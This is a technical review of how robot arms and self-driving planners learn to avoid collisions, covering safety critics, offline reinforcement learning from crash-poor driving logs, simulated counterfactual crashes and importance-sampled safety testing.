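Two studies from 2026 counted failures while real robot arms learned with a safety critic. Such arms work in a small fixed area at low speed. A moving car has less time to hand over control and can't always stop in place, so the failure counts may not apply to vehicles.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe FARL, a system that uses a learned model of a robot arm's surroundings to simulate the next few steps and estimate the risk of failure. If the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The model and the recovery policy are learned from demonstrations and stay fixed while the task policy improves, which rules out forgetting. The real arm had to push an object without hitting a wall, push an object around a moving obstacle, and roll a ball towards a target without letting it leave the field.

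Over 50 training episodes per task, FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learner without protection. The count includes every step spent in a failed state, so longer failures count more. In simulation, the average reduction was 43.6%. Replacing FARL's predictions with the kind of critic used in *Recovery RL* led to more failures on all four simulated tasks. The largest gap was in a ball game, with 1,687 failed episodes using the critic and 879 using FARL's predictions. Even with FARL, the simulated arms failed hundreds or thousands of times in a million steps.

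The comparison also leaves out the failures in the demonstrations. For each task on the real arm, Li and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes steering the arm into the failures it was likely to meet. The demonstrations are worthwhile only if they prevent more damage in later training than they caused.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) hands control to a recovery policy when the estimated risk is high or when the critic has too little data to estimate it reliably. One network estimates both the risk and the *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. A real robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. Each method had three three-hour sessions.

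| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety critic | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary safety critic with recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

All three versions with a critic used the same recovery policy. The risk-only version did about as well as the ordinary critic, so almost all of SEVI's advantage came from handing control to that policy when the critic's estimate was uncertain. This is the best evidence among these studies that a robot should treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous.

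Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed trials to set the two limits before training. SEVI avoided 41 unsafe events in a session compared with having no critic, so it would take more than one session to offset the 50 failures. The limits stay fixed afterwards, so the net reduction in unsafe events grows with further training.

In tests on recorded USB trials, the critic also failed to flag 18% of the unsafe ones under familiar conditions. When the researchers added distracting objects and changed the cable layout, it missed 43%, even though it is designed to detect when it lacks data. The ordinary critic missed 49%.

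## Learning avoidance from recorded driving with few collisions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, so the training causes no crashes. Ordinary driving is cheap to record, but people rarely crash, and a thousand-hour log may contain no collisions. A program trained on such a log has to evaluate dangerous actions that no driver in the log took.

### How many crashes a driving log contains

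Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

For comparison, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a public dataset of 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 25,600 miles. The last column of the table gives the number of crashes expected over this distance at the human crash rates.

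| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected in nuPlan at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.10 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.005 |

Ten datasets of this size would together contain about one injury crash. US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, including those in minor crashes. The national road safety agency estimates that police miss 60% of crashes that only damage property. Even if they missed that share of all crashes, nuPlan would still contain only about 0.2 crashes.

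In the earlier calculation, measuring a crash risk of 0.2 to within 10% took 80 crashes. At the human rate, 80 injury crashes would take 21 million miles of driving, or more than 800 datasets the size of nuPlan. The crashes would also have to be of the same kind. Waymo's entire record contains about 180 injury crashes, including seven with pedestrians and nine with cyclists. Safer driving makes the shortage worse, since Waymo's cars drive more than five times as far per injury crash as people do.

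Near misses are more common, but they can't replace crashes in measuring the risk of the last step.

### Why the program prefers actions it has not seen

An offline learner usually looks for the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a car is closing in on a slow lorry, and in the log drivers always braked in this situation, either gently or hard. The program compares five actions:

| Action | In the log? | True value | Estimated value |
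| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake gently | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Brake hard | yes | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | no | −30 | −12 |
| Swerve left | no | −20 | 4 |
| Swerve right | no | −20 | 9 |

The program chooses to swerve right, the action whose value it overestimates most. This overestimate is an example of *extrapolation error*. The network's estimates for braking are accurate because the log has many examples of braking, but it has to extrapolate for the other actions. If the log has no crashes, the network was trained only on good outcomes, so its extrapolated estimates tend to be too high.

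Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier situations. With a discount of 0.9, the situation one step earlier gets a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A car that learned while driving would eventually try the swerve, crash and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never gets this correction, however long it trains on the same log.

The program tends to overestimate the action it picks, even if its errors are too low as often as too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the largest of ten is about +3 on average, and the largest of a hundred is about +5. The more untried actions the program compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) describes this overestimation as a core difficulty of offline reinforcement learning.

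*CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case on nuScenes, a dataset of real city driving. The program proposed several paths for each recorded scene and rewarded those that stayed close to the driver's path and did not touch the recorded positions of other road users. It also used a learned model, trained only on expert driving, to predict what would happen next.

The test was *open-loop*, meaning that the program planned up to three seconds ahead from each recorded scene but no car followed the plan. A program trained only by imitation planned a collision in 0.22% of cases, averaged over three planning horizons. One trained only by reinforcement learning did so in 4.93% of cases, and its planned positions were 6.6 m from the driver's on average, compared with 0.66 m for imitation. One trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning did almost as badly,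 planning a collision in 4.32% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues attribute these failures to over-optimistic value estimates for actions outside the data. Their final system trains an imitation policy and a reinforcement learning policy in parallel. It regularly compares their scores and, if the gap is large enough, copies some or all of the stronger policy's weights to the weaker one. This kept the value estimates from growing out of control and reduced planned collisions to 0.18%, a large improvement over reinforcement learning alone but only a small one over imitation.

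### Staying close to the log, or distrusting everything else

One remedy is to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. A simple version scores each action as

score(a) = Q(s, a) + λ log b(a|s)

where Q is the estimated value, b is the estimated share of recorded drivers who took action a in situation s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, about 70% of the drivers behind the lorry braked gently, and the program puts the share who swerved right at 0.1%. Gentle braking then scores 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 and the swerve scores 9 − 6.9 = 2.1, so the car brakes.

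The same penalty also keeps the car close to the recorded drivers' habits. If 1% of them changed lanes smoothly, and the program correctly estimates the value of this at 10, the lane change scores 10 − 4.6 = 5.4, which is still lower than the score for braking. If most drivers in the log follow too closely, the car will tend to do the same.

*TD3+BC* uses a similar penalty, based on the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never estimates the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates a value for each situation that lies between the average and the best of the recorded actions. If two recorded actions worth 0 and 10 are equally common, a typical setting gives the situation a value of 7. The policy then copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those worth more than this value.

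The other common remedy is to lower the estimates for unseen actions. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) does this during training by lowering the values of actions missing from the log and raising the values of those in it. A program can also subtract the disagreement among several critics from their average estimate, much as Kahn and colleagues made their collision estimates more cautious. If the critics' estimates for the swerve average 9 with a standard deviation of 6, the program uses 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats all of these methods as ways of controlling actions outside the data.

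Lowering the values of rare actions can make a car too timid, because safe ones, such as an evasive lane change, lose value in the same way as reckless ones. On an unfamiliar road, most ways of making progress may look bad, and creeping along may look best.

### DiDrive: both remedies on the same data

*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods in the driving simulator CARLA. All of them learned from the same set of more than 7,000 recorded drives in one simulated town, with 1.1 million steps in total. An expert policy produced 80% of the data, and a policy that acted at random produced the rest. The penalty was 100 points for a collision and the same for leaving the road.

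The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning the policy's commands moved the simulated car and so affected the situations it faced next. The table shows the results of 100 drives per town in the densest traffic, with 60 other vehicles. A drive succeeded if the car did not hit anything or leave the road within 1,000 steps. Diffusion-QL and DiDrive both propose actions with a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into actions resembling the recorded ones.

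| Method | Success, training town | Distance, training town | Success, new town | Distance, new town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 33% | 237 m | 58% | 264 m |
| TD3+BC | 72% | 238 m | 35% | 251 m |
| CQL | 74% | 245 m | 70% | 145 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 222 m | 66% | 199 m |
| DiDrive | 85% | 254 m | 81% | 283 m |

In the new town, CQL succeeded almost as often as before but covered little more than half the distance, and Guo and colleagues call it "overly timid". TD3+BC kept driving but succeeded only half as often. It also alternated between accelerating too hard and almost stopping, perhaps because it had copied some of the random driving in its data. IQL did better in the new town than in the one it trained on, which suggests that results can vary a good deal between tests.

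DiDrive gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than expected, so its training does not depend on values for unrecorded actions. When driving, it generates 32 candidate actions and takes the one that a group of critics rates highest on average. It also limits how much any single extreme outcome can change the value estimates, because rare collision penalties otherwise make training unstable. When Guo and colleagues removed the weighting and these stabilising measures together, the success rate in dense traffic fell from 85% to 44%.

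DiDrive also processes its inputs differently, with one module that strengthens the signals from nearby vehicles ahead and another that filters out signals from harmless objects, such as distant obstacles. In dense traffic, the full system collided on 13% of drives, compared with 18% without the module for nearby vehicles. With 100 drives each, that difference could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues give no separate collision rates for the competing methods, but DiDrive had the highest success rate at all three traffic densities in both towns, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

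Even the best of these policies is far from ready for the road, and DiDrive has not driven a real car. That policy had 13 collisions in 100 simulated drives averaging 254 m, or about one every 2 km. Vehicles on US roads had about one police-recorded crash per 300,000 miles (480,000 km) in 2022. Simulated traffic this dense is harder than average driving, and police don't record every minor collision, but neither difference could explain a gap that large.

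### Using collisions to judge and successes to imitate

A program that copies recorded actions will learn to crash if it copies a driver who crashed, but if it discards the recording, it loses evidence about danger. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, therefore trained the critic on both successes and failures, and the policy on successes alone.

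Suppose two recorded drives passed a table safely, one by 5 cm and the other by 30 cm. Without any collision data, IQL might value the close pass at 10 and the wide one at 9.8, since the close pass is slightly quicker. The policy would copy both about equally. The program then adds drives in which the robot took a similar close line and hit the table. The policy never copies actions from drives that ended in a crash, but these drives lower the value of the close pass to 6. The policy's weights depend exponentially on the difference in value, so at the study's setting it now copies the wide pass e^3.8, or about 45, times as strongly as the close one.

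Wang and colleagues studied the task of reaching a goal in a cluttered room using a laser scanner, without a map for planning the route. They collected collisions in a simulator by letting an already trained policy drive and storing its failures separately from its successes. Nine in ten of the 200,000 samples came from successful drives, and the remaining 20,000 or so came from drives that ended in a collision. No drive lasted more than 200 steps, so the samples from failed drives represent at least 100 crashes.

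Wang and colleagues took only 1.5% of each training batch for the critic, about four samples in 256, from failed drives to avoid making the robot too cautious. They tested each method on 50 simulated tasks in each of three rooms and repeated the test three times.

| Method | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Reached the goal, all rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of successes | 13.1% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
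| IQL, successes only | 12.3% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| IQL, successes and collisions mixed | 14.8% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| IQL, collisions for the critic only | 10.9% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

Simply mixing in the collisions gave the worst result. Using them only for the critic gave the best, but it improved on IQL without collision data by only 1.4 percentage points, or six or seven drives in 450, and both figures varied by more than that between runs. The experiment is fair evidence against simple mixing but weak evidence that collision data help. With the mixture, the policy copied actions from failed drives and the critic presumably saw many more of them, so the experiment also doesn't show why the mixture did worse.

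Wang and colleagues then ran the policies on a real wheeled robot and a real four-legged one without further training. Their own version reached its goals without a collision and avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, while the other methods hit obstacles or got stuck. They published the routes and videos but no collision rates for these trials.

### Cues that the log leaves out

Human drivers often act on information that the log doesn't record, such as a pedestrian's glance or the feel of a slippery road. In the earlier parked van example, this missing information made driving on look safer than it was. Missing information can also make the safer action look like the more dangerous one.

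Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to a crossing. In 100 of them, a pedestrian is about to step out, and the driver can tell from the pedestrian's face, which the log doesn't show. Drivers brake in 90 of these 100 cases and, for other reasons, in 90 of the remaining 900. When a pedestrian steps out, the car hits them 10% of the time if the driver brakes and 50% if the driver doesn't. There are no collisions in the other 900 approaches.

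The log then contains 180 approaches with braking, of which nine (5%) ended in a collision, and 820 without braking, of which five (0.6%) did. Braking appears about eight times as dangerous as driving on because drivers brake mostly when there is already danger. A program that can't see the pedestrian's face would therefore learn to drive on.

| Rule | Collisions in 1,000 approaches |
| --- | --- |
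| Drivers who can read the pedestrian's face | 14 |
| A program that brakes as often as they do, but without seeing the face | 43 |
| A program that always drives on, as the log suggests | 50 |
| A program that always brakes | 10 |

Ten times as many recordings would give the same percentages. Keeping the program close to the recorded behaviour barely helps here, because it copies how often drivers brake but can't copy when they brake.

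Recording more of what drivers see would help models learn to avoid collisions. The public version of nuPlan includes camera and laser data for only 128 of its 1,282 hours of driving, according to *Towards learning-based planning*.

### Road users who would have reacted

A recording shows one action by the driver and how others responded to it. If a program tests a different action by replaying the recording, it assumes that everyone else would have moved the same way. *CoIRL-AD* makes this assumption when it checks its proposed paths for collisions.

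Replaying recorded driving can misjudge the risk of an action because the other cars don't react to it. Suppose a car waits at a merge while another drives past. If the program replays the scene with the waiting car going first, the two collide. Nine out of ten drivers might have braked to let it in, so the replay makes merging look much too dangerous. A replay can also make an action look too safe. A gap in the next lane may stay open in the recording, but the driver behind it might have sped up to close it if the car had started to move over.

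More recordings don't solve this problem, because every replay rests on the same assumption. A critic trained only on recorded actions and their outcomes avoids this error, because its data include others' real reactions. But those data don't show how others would react to actions that were never recorded.

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, penalise actions that do not fit with what the other road users did in the recording. Their measure is

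shift = log [ p(others' movements | recorded action) / p(others' movements | new action) ]

Suppose drivers in the log go first at half of all merges and wait at the other half. When they go first, the other car brakes 90% of the time. When they wait, it keeps going 95% of the time. The program evaluates going first in a recording where the driver waited and the other car kept going. An ordinary penalty for unusual actions would not apply, because going first is common in the log. But the other car keeps going only 10% of the time when the driver goes first, so the shift is log(0.95 / 0.10), or about 2.3. The program subtracts a penalty if the shift exceeds a set tolerance.

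Estimating these probabilities directly would be very hard, since each involves the paths of dozens of vehicles, so Selim and colleagues train two classifiers instead. The first learns to distinguish real combinations of the car's path and the other vehicles' paths from combinations in which the program has replaced the car's path with its own proposal. The second learns to make the same distinction from the car's path alone. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves only the part that depends on how the car's path relates to the others.

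This method does not predict how others would have reacted, but it can reject safe actions because its penalty measures whether the recorded data contain a combination of actions rather than its danger. For example, in a recording where the driver went first and the other car braked, waiting has a shift of log(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9, even though waiting would have been safe.

The training data were 744,832 3.2-second stretches of driving from nuPlan. A stretch got a fixed return of −5 if it included a collision or if the car left the drivable area by more than half a metre. Selim and colleagues don't report how many stretches got this penalty, but few can have contained a real crash. The reward also falls as the time to a possible collision gets shorter, so close calls give the critics some information about danger. Five critics estimate the value of each proposed path, and the program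 subtracts their disagreement from their average estimate.

*NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, criticises open-loop tests for ignoring how road users affect each other. Its simulator runs closed-loop tests in two versions. As *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) explains, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a standard driver model that responds to the traffic around them. Selim and colleagues used both versions to compare three ways of training the same network:

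| Test set | Other vehicles | Imitation | Offline learning without the interaction penalty | Offline learning with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Val14 | replayed | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Val14 | reacting | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Test14-Hard | replayed | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Test14-Hard | reacting | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Test14-Random | replayed | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Test14-Random | reacting | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

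The penalty helped most on the two Test14 sets when other vehicles reacted, which is where it should help if it works as intended. On Val14 the gains were no larger than the variation between stages of training. The reacting vehicles follow a formula, so these tests can't show how human drivers would respond.

According to *GPD-1* (2024), the score runs from 0 to 100 and combines factors such as obeying traffic rules, resembling human driving and reaching the goal. Selim and colleagues don't report collisions separately, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

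On InterPlan, a set of harder interactive scenarios, the system scored 51.1 when pedestrians crossed unexpectedly, compared with 43.6 for the next best planner. It scored 51.8 when the car had to steer around an obstacle, compared with 73.0 for the best planner. Drivers seldom have to leave their normal path, so the penalties for unusual actions may have made the system less likely to do so, although the study does not test this explanation.

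Selim and colleagues also ran the policy on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed another vehicle, dealt with one that overtook it and drove through curves on its own. The researchers describe these trials as qualitative evidence and give no count of collisions or interventions.

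## Producing the missing collisions in simulation

A program can rebuild an ordinary scene from a driving log in a simulator, have the car act differently than the driver did, and record the crash that follows. Researchers call such a drive *counterfactual* because it starts from a real situation and then departs from what happened.

In the earlier example, every driver behind the slow lorry braked, so the offline learner had to guess what would happen if the car swerved right. A simulator can carry out the swerve and show what happens. The log no longer has to cover every action, but the prediction now depends on how accurate the simulator is. For example, if a car pulls out at a merge, the oncoming driver might fail to brake 20% of the time in reality but only 10% in the simulator. Simulating a million merges would then make the estimate of collision risk very precise, but it would still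 be too low.

### From a recorded scene to a trained critic

Noguchi and Yamamoto used simulated crashes to train a planner that drives from camera images alone. They started from the 20-second city scenes in nuScenes. The pipeline in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* has five steps:

1. A neural network learns from a scene's recorded images to draw what the cameras would see from other positions.
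2. A driving policy takes control at some point in the scene and steers the simulated car using these images. The program starts a new drive every three seconds of the recording, so each scene yields about six.
3. If the car hits something, leaves the road or strays from its route, the drive ends with a penalty of 10 points. Otherwise it ends with the scene.
4. A critic learns from the stored drives by bootstrapping, which passes the crash penalty back to earlier steps.
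5. The planner chooses among 4,096 possible paths and learns to prefer those that the critic rates above average.

Like other offline learners, the planner needs a penalty on untried actions because it learns off-policy from these stored drives. The usual penalty keeps it close to the actions of the policy that gathered the data, which here often ended in a crash. Noguchi and Yamamoto instead keep it close to the human driver's recorded path, adjusted to the simulated car's position.

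The tests covered 137 ordinary scenes and 20 emergencies, in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front or blocks the lane. With no penalty, the planner avoided a collision in only 13% of the emergency drives. With the usual penalty, it avoided a collision in 82% of them but completed 16% of its route in ordinary scenes. With the human path as a guide, it avoided a collision in 70% of the emergency drives and completed 53% of its route in ordinary scenes.

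### Which crashes to collect

The results depended heavily on how the researchers produced the crashes. Most of the data came from VAD, a planner trained by imitation, with random noise added to its planned positions. A second policy chose its paths at random. The table compares planners trained on different mixtures of this data, all with the same penalty settings.

| Source of the training drives | Ordinary scenes without a collision | Ordinary route completed | Emergencies without a collision |
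| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Noise of 0.2 | 42% | 41% | 55% |
| Noise of 0.4 | 61% | 71% | 31% |
| Random paths | 55% | 67% | 26% |
| Noise of 0.2 and random paths | 64% | 72% | 25% |
| Noise of 0.2 and 0.4 | 49% | 47% | 72% |
| Noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 45% | 47% | 49% |

Random paths cover the widest range of actions, but the planner trained on them did worse in emergencies than one trained by imitation alone. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that the planner learns to keep going even when it should stop, because driving straight on compares well with the many absurd swerves. With less noise, the crashes come from the kind of driving the planner would do, and the critic learns to rate that driving lower.

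The last row casts some doubt on this explanation. Adding the mildest noise to the best mixture cut the share of emergencies without a collision from 72% to 49%, although the two milder noise levels together had given 71%. With only 20 emergency scenes, some of these differences may come from chance in training or testing. The mixture that did best in emergencies still led to a collision in half of the ordinary scenes, so none of these planners is close to driving safely.

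More crashes are not always better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues let simulated robots continue after a collision and found that a limit of two collisions per attempt sped up learning. With a limit of 50, the robots did worse throughout training than robots restarted after every collision. A robot stuck against an obstacle keeps producing nearly the same crash, and these repeats take the place of more useful experience. A filter that kept only collisions at a sufficiently different angle from the last discarded 94% of those recorded with a limit of 50.

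### How far the simulated car can stray

The network that draws the camera images was trained only on views from the recorded route, so its images get worse as the car moves away from it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this by comparing the statistics of drawn and real images. They concluded that the images were realistic enough up to about 0.6 m to either side of the recorded path. A full lane change moves the car about three metres or more sideways. The simulator can therefore fill gaps in the log close to what the driver did, but a swerve like the one behind the lorry may go too far from the recorded path to simulate realistically.

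Lin and colleagues worked within this limit. They rotated and stretched the path proposed by an existing planner into 21 variants and simulated each one. The program discarded drives that strayed too far from the recording and continued only the most promising of the rest. A network called an adapter then learned to correct the original planner's paths, and a value model learned to predict each path's consequences over the next 1.25 seconds. Only the value model trained on drives with collisions, so the adapter never learned to copy them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues divided the data the same way for their indoor robots.

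On the road, the adapter would propose 20 paths and the car would take the one the value model rates highest. In 70 unfamiliar simulated scenes, this raised the non-collision score of a planner called UniAD from 56.6 to 69.5 out of 100. Two other planners both started at 64.8, and their scores rose to 71.0 and 68.3.

In ten scenes with an aggressive vehicle, UniAD's non-collision score barely changed, from 76.2 to 76.8, and another planner's fell from 80.9 to 72.0. However, UniAD's share of the route completed rose from 11% to 95%. The non-collision score covers only the time until the drive ends, so a car that crashes or leaves the road early has less time to lose points. A simple planner that completed only 5% of the route had the highest non-collision score, 93.5.

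The collision part of the value model also contributed little in ordinary scenes. UniAD scored 70.8 without it and without the adapter, compared with 71.5 with the complete value model. Lin and colleagues report a larger benefit in the aggressive scenes, where removing the collision part caused more drives to end early. Much of the overall improvement seems to come from better route-following.

### Letting other vehicles react

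In Lin and colleagues' ordinary scenes, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, which causes the problems described in the last section. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recording with a learned *world model*, a network that predicts how all the road users will move in the next half second, given what the car has just done. If the car pulls out, the simulated driver behind it can brake. The model works with positions, speeds and a map, so it has no camera images to distort.

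The planner first learned by imitation and then drove in the world model. A critic learned from these drives to predict whether a collision would follow within a short time, such as 2.5 seconds. In use, the planner proposes a half-second movement, and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the planner proposes another movement, using the rejected ones as additional input. It can do this up to five times before it has to move.

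The choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| Threshold | Warnings that were correct | Collisions predicted | Time between warning and collision | Collision rate | Progress compared with the human driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 seconds | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 seconds | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 1.0 seconds | 2.00% | 94.7% |

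At the lowest threshold, four out of five warnings were false and the car made much less progress. At the highest, the critic missed most collisions and left little time to avoid the rest. Guo and colleagues chose the middle threshold. At that threshold, the collision rate with reacting traffic in Waymax, a simulator that uses recordings from Waymo's cars, was 1.68%, compared with 2.36% for the best of the other planners.

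Training on simulated crashes reduced the planner's collision rate only slightly, from 2.34% with imitation alone to about 2.2% with further reinforcement learning in the world model. The rest of the improvement came from using the critic while driving. The planner also had to take its rejected movements into account, because drawing another movement from the same options only lowered the rate to 2.09%.

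The world model learned from recordings of people driving, which contain hardly any crashes. It is therefore extrapolating when it predicts what a driver does in the last second before an impact, as a critic does when it estimates the value of an action missing from the log. In the tests, the other vehicles followed a standard driver model instead of the world model, so the planner was not just exploiting quirks of the simulator it trained in, though the driver model is also a simplification.

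### Learning from a planner's own failures

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected only the failures that an already capable planner still had. The planner, a vision-language model, had learned to drive by imitation. They ran it on its training scenes in NAVSIM and kept the paths that caused a collision or left the road. NAVSIM is a simulator that checks a planned four-second path against the recorded movements of other road users.

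To find the smallest change that would have made each path safe, the program then searched a collection of real human paths for one that resembled the failed path, and tested the human path in the same scene. This produced 32,650 failures paired with corrections. The planner learned to describe each failure, such as which vehicle it would hit and when, and to produce the corrected path. Further training used reinforcement learning, with a reward that was always higher for a safe path than for an unsafe one. In normal use, the planner produces a path directly, without the description or correction.

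The overall driving score rose from 87.7 to 91.7 out of 100, but the score for avoiding collisions barely changed, from 98.6 to 98.7. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and making faster progress. Without the corrections, reinforcement learning alone lowered the collision score to 97.8 because the planner gave up some safety to make more progress.

The next table shows how well each of the four systems avoided collisions with and without learning from simulated failures. The tests are too different to compare one row with another.

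| Study | Test | Without simulated failures | With simulated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noguchi and Yamamoto | 20 emergencies | 34% | 72% |
| Lin and colleagues | 70 unfamiliar scenes, UniAD | 56.6 | 69.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Waymax, reacting traffic | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | NAVSIM | 98.6 | 98.7 |

The large gains come from planners that crashed often to begin with. Planners that rarely crash in simulation have less to gain, and any improvement could be smaller than the simulator's own error.

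### Making test traffic more dangerous

Simulated crashes can also help to measure how safe a finished car is. In realistic traffic, even a simulated car may have to drive millions of kilometres before it crashes often enough to estimate a rate. Engineers can shorten the test by making other drivers behave dangerously more often, then using importance sampling to convert the result into an estimate for normal traffic. This reverses the earlier use of importance sampling, which was to make estimates about dangerous driving from data on cautious driving.

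Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one test out of 10,000, and the car fails to avoid a crash in 20% of these cases. The natural crash rate is then 0.00002 per test. If the simulated drivers cut in during half of all tests, the car crashes in 10% of them. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, which brings the estimate back to 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002. In general, the estimate is

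crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all tests that end in a crash

Here n is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability of the other drivers' actions in natural traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the test.

Measuring the rate to within 10% would take about five million tests in natural traffic and about 900 in the more dangerous traffic. The number of crashes would be similar, at about 100 and 90 respectively. The method reduces the driving needed, but it still requires the minimum number of crashes calculated earlier.

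*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* applied this formula to whole traffic environments in 2021. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when the other vehicles should make a dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Most moments in traffic pose no danger and only add noise to the training, so they removed these moments and connected the critical ones directly. In a simpler task, where the other vehicles only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on all the steps, failed to learn that task.

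Feng and colleagues had to train the dangerous traffic off-policy, using data gathered with a fixed behaviour policy. When they instead trained it on data from its own latest policy, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate.

They compared the two kinds of traffic on a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 m of driving per test:

| | Natural traffic | Dangerous traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
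| Crashes per million tests, before reweighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Tests needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Crashes expected in those tests | 30 | 290 |

The dangerous traffic needed about 2,100 times fewer tests, and the reweighted crash rate matched the natural one to within the precision of the test. The faster test had about ten times as many crashes (bottom row, calculated from the other two), which would be unacceptable on a road but harms no one in a simulator. The reduction was similar on a simulated roundabout, which needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million.

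The method only works if the coverage condition holds, meaning that any sequence of actions that could lead to a crash in natural traffic is also possible in the test. If the simulated drivers never stop suddenly on a clear road, the test will miss every crash that such stops would cause, and reweighting the results can't recover them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a successor to this work, mixes natural behaviour with behaviour chosen for its danger. If natural behaviour makes up a tenth of the mixture, every action remains at least a tenth as likely as in natural traffic, so no single action gets a weight above 10. Actions missing from the model of natural traffic still won't appear in the test.

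*TeraSim* (2025) builds the same reweighting into a traffic simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the method, a test that independent examiners can run without knowing how a car's software works. It combines the reweighted crash rate with a kind of driving test in situations such as following another car or dealing with one that cuts in. Liu and colleagues consider the driving test necessary because, according to a study they cite, over 90% of driverless-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

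### From the simulator to the road

The usefulness of simulated crashes depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. The simulator that Lin and colleagues used sometimes gets the outlines of vehicles wrong and counts a near miss as a collision. A critic trained on such errors will learn to keep too far away from other cars. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that simulators also simplify friction and momentum, and that the widely used CARLA has no potholes or brick roads.

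Aich and colleagues tested whether scores calculated from recordings predict how well a planner drives. They scored 82 versions of a planner on recorded data, then had each one drive 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. An older score, based on large steering errors, had a correlation of only 0.22 with driving quality, where 1 is a perfect match. The best existing score reached 0.61. Their own score gives more weight to errors in scenes where the planner is uncertain. They measure this uncertainty with dropout, as Kahn and colleagues did for collision predictions. The new score had a correlation of 0.69, so it accounts for just under half of the variation in driving quality.

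Even this figure may be too favourable for comparing good planners. Aich and colleagues included planners from early in training and others they had deliberately weakened, and telling a poor planner from a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. They also found that NAVSIM's overall score, which RefineDrive improved by four points, matched driving quality in CARLA less well than their own score did. A gain of a few points on NAVSIM's score is therefore weak evidence that a planner drives better, and even weaker evidence that it crashes less often.

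Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with small real vehicles trained on real recordings. Their score predicted driving quality best in short indoor tests with traffic lights and moving toys. On longer outdoor drives with a radio-controlled car, a plain measure of steering and throttle errors was the better predictor. They have not tried the method on full-size cars.

Policies trained in simulation can work on real robots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one in four cluttered indoor settings. The robots reached their goals through narrow gaps, while robots whose training restarted after every collision got stuck or hit something. These were demonstrations, and the researchers report no collision rates. The four driving systems compared above have been tested only in simulation.

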